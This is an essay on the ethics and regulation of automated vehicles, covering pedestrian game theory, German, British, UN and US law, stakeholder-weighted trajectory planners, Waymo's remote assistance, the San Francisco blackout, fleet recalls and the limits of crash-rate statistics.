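Two outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. With human drivers, pedestrians often wait because the driver might be drunk, distracted or simply aggressive. If $f$ is the chance that the car doesn't stop, stepping out is worthwhile only when

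$$(1-f)\times 1-f\times 1{,}000>0,$$

so $f$ has to be below about one in 1,000. An automated car that always gives way removes this doubt, and the pedestrian can step out every time. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity. Cities might become more pleasant to walk in as a result, but automated cars would be slow there and fewer people might want one.

Pedestrians' reactions can also offset a gain in safety. Suppose a car passes twenty people per kilometre who would like to cross. With human drivers, two step out, and one encounter in 20,000 ends in a collision. With cautious automated cars, fifteen step out, and one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision. The automated car is five times as safe in each encounter, but it has 1.5 collisions per 10,000 kilometres where the human driver has one. If each stop takes six seconds, the delay rises from 12 seconds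 per kilometre to 90. These numbers are also invented, and real pedestrians may become more careful after a few late stops. But an engineer who assumed that two people would still step out would underestimate both the delay and the collisions by a factor of 7.5.

Most of the simulations of risk-sharing planners couldn't detect this effect because they moved the other road users along fixed paths. A test with recorded traffic has the same limitation, since the people in the recording were reacting to a human driver.

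Yoo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective*, proposes that some automated vehicles give priority to people outside and others to the people inside, without pedestrians knowing which type is approaching. The proposal aims to accommodate different moral preferences while discouraging pedestrians from taking advantage of the cars. Yoo models this as a Bayesian game, in which players know only the probability of facing each type of opponent, and considers allocating one of the types at random.

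With the payoffs above, the remedy would work if just 1% of cars drove on, because a pedestrian who couldn't tell them apart from the rest would always wait. But the threat works only if those cars actually hit people they could have avoided, some of whom will be children or will have misjudged the distance. Prioritizing passengers isn't enough to make a car drive on, because normal braking for a pedestrian rarely endangers anyone inside. A regulator would have to approve a car that hits people to save time, and no prisoner's dilemma or survey comes close to justifying that. Signals at busy crossings would reduce the delay with much less harm. A city could also decide that pedestrians should have the advantage and accept slower cars.

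Human drivers can exploit caution in the same way. Someone who knows that an automated car will always brake to keep its distance can safely cut in front of it. This makes selfish settings more attractive as considerate ones spread, because a car in Mad Max mode gains most when the cars around it are in Chill mode and leave large gaps. A rule that minimises deaths would also give people a reason to travel with others, since the car would sacrifice a lone passenger to save two pedestrians but might not sacrifice three passengers. Few people would act on this because such events are so rare, but the right setting still depends partly on how people behave once they know about it.

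### What the law has settled

Germany has gone furthest in regulating crash dilemmas. In 2017, a commission appointed by the transport minister reported that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other", as Bracanović quotes it. The commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several, and distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical condition. It allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries in general, but said that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

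The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires automated vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm and ranks human life above everything else the law protects. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The age ranking that Evans and colleagues use as an illustration would therefore be illegal in Germany.

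Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, discusses the act's "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas. The section gives no rule about numbers, so it doesn't settle whether a car may swerve into one person to avoid five. Being a passenger is arguably a position and not a personal characteristic. If so, the section doesn't clearly forbid an egoistic setting of the ethical knob, although the commission's rule about uninvolved people would. The act also leaves ordinary driving largely open, because it doesn't specify how much delay a smaller risk to life is worth.

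Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads than Great Britain would have without automated vehicles. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

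This standard excludes a car that drives like an average motorist on a bad day, and a profile designed for speeding would probably fail the legality test. But both aims concern the level of safety, so a fleet could meet them while giving cyclists a smaller share of the improvement than car passengers. The principles could address this by, for instance, requiring separate results for each group of road users.

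The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, resolves part of the cyclist example. It advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, so a careful and competent driver would not choose Close. Where there is a solid white line on the driver's side of the centre, a driver may cross it to pass a cyclist only if the cyclist is riding at 10 mph or less. The car has to follow a faster cyclist, as the road authority would like. Where there is an ordinary broken line, the car may choose between Follow and Wide, and careful and competent drivers differ about how long to wait for a gap.

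The United Nations regulations bind the countries that apply them, which include the EU's members, Britain and Japan but not the United States. Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads. It requires a system to be free of unreasonable risk to its passengers and other road users, and not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the system can safely avoid a collision without causing another, it must do so. This last condition does not cover the harder case in which avoiding one collision would cause another. The same UN forum has drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems, which uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard and calls for manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe. The word "unreasonable" leaves room to weigh risk against mobility, but manufacturers and approval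 authorities have to decide how.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the states write most traffic law. NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles listed ethical considerations among the topics companies should address, and suggested that they resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality openly and with input from those affected. The policy was voluntary, and its replacement a year later dropped ethics from the list. NHTSA can still investigate a vehicle and seek a recall when a priority proves dangerous, but by then the manufacturer has already chosen that priority and put the vehicle on the road. NHTSA's answer about Mad Max also depends on having a person behind the wheel, and a driverless car that passes a cyclist too closely has nobody in it to hold responsible.

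## What can human oversight add?

People still write a driverless car's software, answer its requests for help and change it after something goes wrong, even though there is no driver to hold responsible. They may be able to correct priorities that nobody got right in advance. How much they can do depends mostly on how much time they have. Nobody has time to intervene in an emergency swerve, but a person can answer a question from a car that has stopped, and a company or a regulator can change a whole fleet's behaviour over several months.

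### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies them to driving. The tracking condition requires a vehicle's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people involved, including their values, plans and intentions. The tracing condition requires that somebody can answer for that behaviour and knew enough about the system to do so.

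A person at the controls doesn't guarantee safety or a fair division of responsibility. In the Tempe crash, neither the Uber test vehicle's software nor its backup driver responded to the pedestrian in time. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which had designed the system she was supposed to supervise.

A system can also meet one condition and fail the other. If a car always stays behind a bicycle because an engineer wrote that rule, it's clear who should answer for it, but the car doesn't respond to what the passenger and the cyclist want. A planner whose weights came from a million survey answers might respond to more people's reasons, but it would be hard to say who should answer for a particular overtake.

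### Scores that trigger a new plan

When a decision takes seconds, software has to stand in for the people whose reasons matter. The supervisor that Suryana and colleagues built at Delft University of Technology does this with the scores for the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver (the car's occupant). Each score stays at 1 until the car passes some limit, then falls exponentially. For example, once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, the driver's score after $t$ seconds is

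$$R_{\text{driver}}=e^{-0.2(t-10)}.$$

The other scores have the same form, so each reaches 0.7 about 1.8 seconds or metres past its limit.

| Score | Stays at 1 while | Reaches 0.7 when |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the road | It is 1.8 m over the centre line |
| Cyclist's safety | The car is more than 8 m away | It is 6.2 m away |
| Cyclist's comfort | The car has spent less than 5 s within 8 m | It has spent 6.8 s there |
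| Driver | The car has spent less than 10 s within 12 m | It has spent 11.8 s there |

The cyclist's overall score is the product of her two scores. If any stakeholder's score falls below 0.7, the supervisor triggers the planner to search for a new path. The planner normally penalizes breaking traffic rules so heavily that it treats the oncoming lane much like an obstacle. During the new search, it can temporarily lower that penalty and consider paths in the oncoming lane too.

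Suryana and colleagues tested this in one simulated scenario. Without the supervisor, the car repeatedly slowed down and sped up behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the planner found a new path after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed the centre line, overtook and arrived after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores fell during the overtake and then returned to 1. The researchers say the driver's score triggered the new path. By the published formula, however, that score would still have been at least 0.74 at 11.5 seconds, so the simulation may have used slightly different settings.

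The car saved 17 seconds because the planner was allowed to cross the line. A planner with that permission from the start might have overtaken even sooner. The supervisor adds a reason to wait until somebody becomes impatient before relaxing the traffic rule. But relaxing it only makes sense when the driver or the cyclist is dissatisfied. If the policymaker's score had triggered the new search, the planner would have needed to tighten the rule instead.

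The published limits also have odd consequences. No car can overtake on an ordinary road while staying 6.2 metres from a cyclist. At 1.5 metres, the cyclist's safety score is 0.27, so every normal overtake breaks the threshold, and a supervisor that applied its own rule literally would require another new plan halfway through the overtake. A car that followed 13 metres behind the cyclist for the rest of the trip would keep all three scores at 1, even though the passenger would arrive just as late as if it followed closely. This is because the driver's score measures time spent close to the bicycle, which is only a rough substitute for delay.

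Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between reasons, and they leave the choice between new plans to later work. They also note that a threshold can't capture how human drivers judge a gap in oncoming traffic or the view over a hill. The car is slow to replan when the threshold is low and replans too often when it is high.

### Weighing the stakeholders

Their other paper deals with the choice of a new plan. A car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic. Once a score drops below 0.7, the planner generates four trajectories: following, and overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. The software averages each stakeholder's score over a trajectory $T$ and combines the averages:

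$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_i\,S_i(T)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The balance function $B(w)$ is 1 when the weights are equal, falls as they become less equal, and is 0 if any stakeholder has no weight.

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. In the running example, that would mean choosing Close, the option the cyclist fears most. The way the software calculates her safety score may explain this ranking. Under the published formula, widening the gap from 1 metre to 2 raises her score only from 0.25 to 0.30, and only while the car is near her. The score is averaged over the whole trajectory, so a frightening second beside the car has little effect on it.

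Suryana and colleagues found that different weights led to different trajectories being chosen, and that small changes in the weights could abruptly change the choice, as they can with a simple weighted sum. The balance function doesn't prevent this. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four trajectories' scores by the same number and can't change which one is chosen. The function matters only when comparing different sets of weights. Suryana and colleagues don't specify which weights to use.

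The method may be more useful for inspecting a car than for driving one. A regulator could record which trajectories a car chooses and work out which weights would explain them, without seeing the manufacturer's code. If the car's overtakes made sense only with almost no weight on the cyclist, the regulator could object to that weighting specifically, and the manufacturer would have to explain it.

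### Advice from a distance

When a driverless car has minutes rather than seconds to respond, it can request advice from a person elsewhere who doesn't steer it. This is called remote assistance. Waymo (2024) compared it to phoning a friend and said the software remains in control of the vehicle at all times. The company published more detail in February 2026, after members of Congress raised concerns about its remote staff.

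According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They respond to specific requests from the software, which may use or reject their advice, but don't monitor the vehicles continuously. Only the US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

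Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour that an assistant is on duty. Whether that is a heavy workload depends on how many rides need help, which nobody outside the company can tell. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. Tesla did disclose that its staff can go beyond giving advice and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

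The report gives a lot of space to latency, the delay in sending information between the vehicle and the assistant. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. According to the report, the worst case at another company, May Mobility, is 500 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would matter a great deal if the assistant were steering. It matters much less when the car has stopped and sent the assistant a question, because the assistant needs far longer than that to understand the scene, though the scene can change in the meantime.

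The companies respond that the software will ignore dangerous or outdated advice, but it hasn't always done so. Senator Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation into a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence. The office asks whether latency or the lack of a US licence contributed to the incident, but it has no evidence that either did.

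This case shows a weakness in the safeguard, although one case can't establish how often this happens. A car requests help when its software can't interpret a situation with confidence, which is also when the software is least able to detect bad advice. Letting the car reject advice therefore protects best against obvious mistakes, such as advice to drive into an object that the sensors clearly detect.

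Remote assistants mostly supply missing facts, such as whether a traffic light has lost power. Some questions also involve values. For example, whether to let a car cross a solid line to get around a broken-down van depends on how much risk and delay the company has told its staff to accept. Responsibility should therefore rest mainly with the company, especially since assistants see only what the car sends them and can't be sure it will follow their advice.

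### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that this process worked without notable problems for several hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

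Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, and emergency workers moved two cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion or other drivers, not dark signals, caused some of the stops. The filing has no separate figure for cars waiting for an assistant.

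A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a queue can form. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. If a blackout raises that to 200, the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute. After five minutes, a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits more than two minutes. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform in an emergency, when many cars meet the same problem at once and a blocked junction does the most harm.

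Waymo mainly changed how its cars request assistance, although hiring more assistants would also help. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also sets off an alert. One decision by a person can then replace hundreds of separate confirmations. This makes better use of people's time, but a mistake in that decision could affect every car in the area.

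Public authorities can also intervene during an incident. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that require automated vehicles to leave an area closed to them during a public safety incident and bar others from entering. The rules also set standards for remote staff. An emergency zone lets a fire chief influence where vehicles go, which no cost function provided for, but it works only if somebody issues the order in time.

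### Goals that people can change

Over months, people can revise the software itself. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* that this is hard when a neural network has learned to drive from examples. If the training data contain bad driving, engineers can't simply remove its influence, because the network has blended it with everything else it learned. They also can't easily find out why the car did something, so they don't know what to change after an incident.

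The paper recommends separating factual questions from ethical ones. Developers would be responsible for determining what the world is like and what will happen in it, and regulators would oversee the choice of which outcomes are good. Neural networks would still recognise objects and predict movements, but a symbolic layer of explicit rules and formulas would do the planning. This layer would contain an ethical goal function like the one the same researchers later tried to estimate in a choice experiment. If a city wanted cars to leave cyclists more room, someone could change a stated goal instead of collecting thousands of examples of considerate overtaking and retraining the network.

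People can exercise control through design and governance, before the car is in a situation where nobody has time to intervene. Gros and colleagues call this putting a "human before the loop". They accept that explicit knowledge has drawbacks. Experts have to write it by hand, they make mistakes, and reasoning slows down as the number of rules grows.

They also propose a feedback loop for keeping the goals up to date:

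1. Researchers draw up a first list of attributes, such as physical harm and legality.
2. Members of the public rank these in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their reasoning and add anything missing.
3. Researchers revise the list, and regulators check that it complies with the law.
4. The process repeats as values and laws change.

People can spot mistakes in explicit goals, such as the odd ranking of traffic offences in the weights from the later experiment. The same mistake inside a neural network might go unnoticed until the car did something strange. But few people could look at a table of a goal function's weights and predict how the car would behave behind a bicycle.

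The loop also collects opinions about values but no evidence from the road. Gros and colleagues believe that a large and representative enough group of participants could produce an exhaustive list of attributes. That seems unlikely, because people can't list considerations for situations that nobody has yet imagined. A loop that also included complaints and incident reports would have a better chance of finding those considerations.

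A car with perfect goals can still misjudge what is happening around it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes its June 2026 recall over construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." Changing the goals would help only with the first cause. If a company can't tell which of the two was at fault, it doesn't know which part of the software to revise.

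### Two recalls and a freeway ban

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one concerning junctions where police direct traffic by hand and the other concerning closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Such a recall commits the company to fixing its software but doesn't by itself take the cars off the road.

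AutoSpies, an enthusiasts' website, also describes the crash behind the first recall. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The car had responded to the officer's instruction only while it could detect him, which is a literal failure of tracking. The crosswalk planner's way of handling blocked views would have helped here, because the order to stop still applied when the officer was hidden.

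Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November. At the four million miles a week Waymo reported in February, the fleet would have driven more than 70 million miles between the crash and the first updates.

The second recall followed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' account of the filing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, saying its cars there were an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three Waymo cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driving on all US freeways. As of 20 November it was still working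 on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

People had already tried to correct this behaviour, and the problem with school buses has a similar history.

| Problem | Earlier correction | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026, filed a recall in June and resumed service in the summer | Eleven incidents in October and November, then the California ban |
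| Passing stopped school buses | Waymo updated the software in late 2025 and filed a recall in December | More violations, and a new NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 |

Most of the school-bus violations under investigation took place after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times. The safety engineer Philip Koopman had already questioned how Waymo tests its quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he also asked whether a move towards end-to-end machine learning had made the fixes harder to get right. Gros and colleagues would predict that difficulty, but Koopman had no inside evidence of it.

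The school-bus case may also involve a conflict between goals. Some cars stopped for a bus but set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes in its description of this defect that Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If that feature contributed, a goal meant to help buses made the children around them less safe. An explicit list of goals might have helped engineers notice this conflict before it affected cars on the road.

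These cases suggest that a feedback loop needs to test whether each revision worked, which the loop proposed by Gros and colleagues doesn't do. For school buses, the test could compare illegal passes per thousand encounters before and after an update. The California ban also shows why somebody outside the company should be able to act. Waymo had voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May, but in the autumn its cars were still using freeways after eight incidents, and three more followed before the state intervened.

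### What a crash rate leaves out

As of June 2026, Waymo claimed that its vehicles, compared with human drivers, had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The separate pedestrian figure is useful for checking how the improvement is shared among road users.

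The best-known outside check is a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. Insurance claims are useful because they don't depend on how a company classifies its own crashes. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it was only partly independent, and it covers only driving before the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

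The recalls are consistent with these figures. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and drive into closed lanes, and nobody has published a comparison showing that Waymo's cars do either more often per mile. The cars may injure far fewer people than human drivers would and still handle construction zones badly.

But most of the problems described above don't show up in a crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents, so they didn't affect the rate. An illegal pass in which no child is hit doesn't affect it either, nor does a car that blocks a junction during a blackout. Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. Even if one in five such incidents normally ended in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in eleven. Construction workers have good reason to object before the first collision.

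A crash rate also doesn't show whether a car drove acceptably before a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. In a crash rate, this is one crash with a pedestrian, which doesn't help the investigators decide whether the car should have been going more slowly on that street.

To oversee automated vehicles, regulators need figures on behavior such as speed near schools, passing distances, entries into closed lanes and time spent blocking traffic. Companies don't always want to publish them. Waymo first claimed that its number of stoppages during the San Francisco blackout was confidential, then released it voluntarily. It told the commission that the release did not waive its confidentiality claim for the stoppage figures in its quarterly reports.
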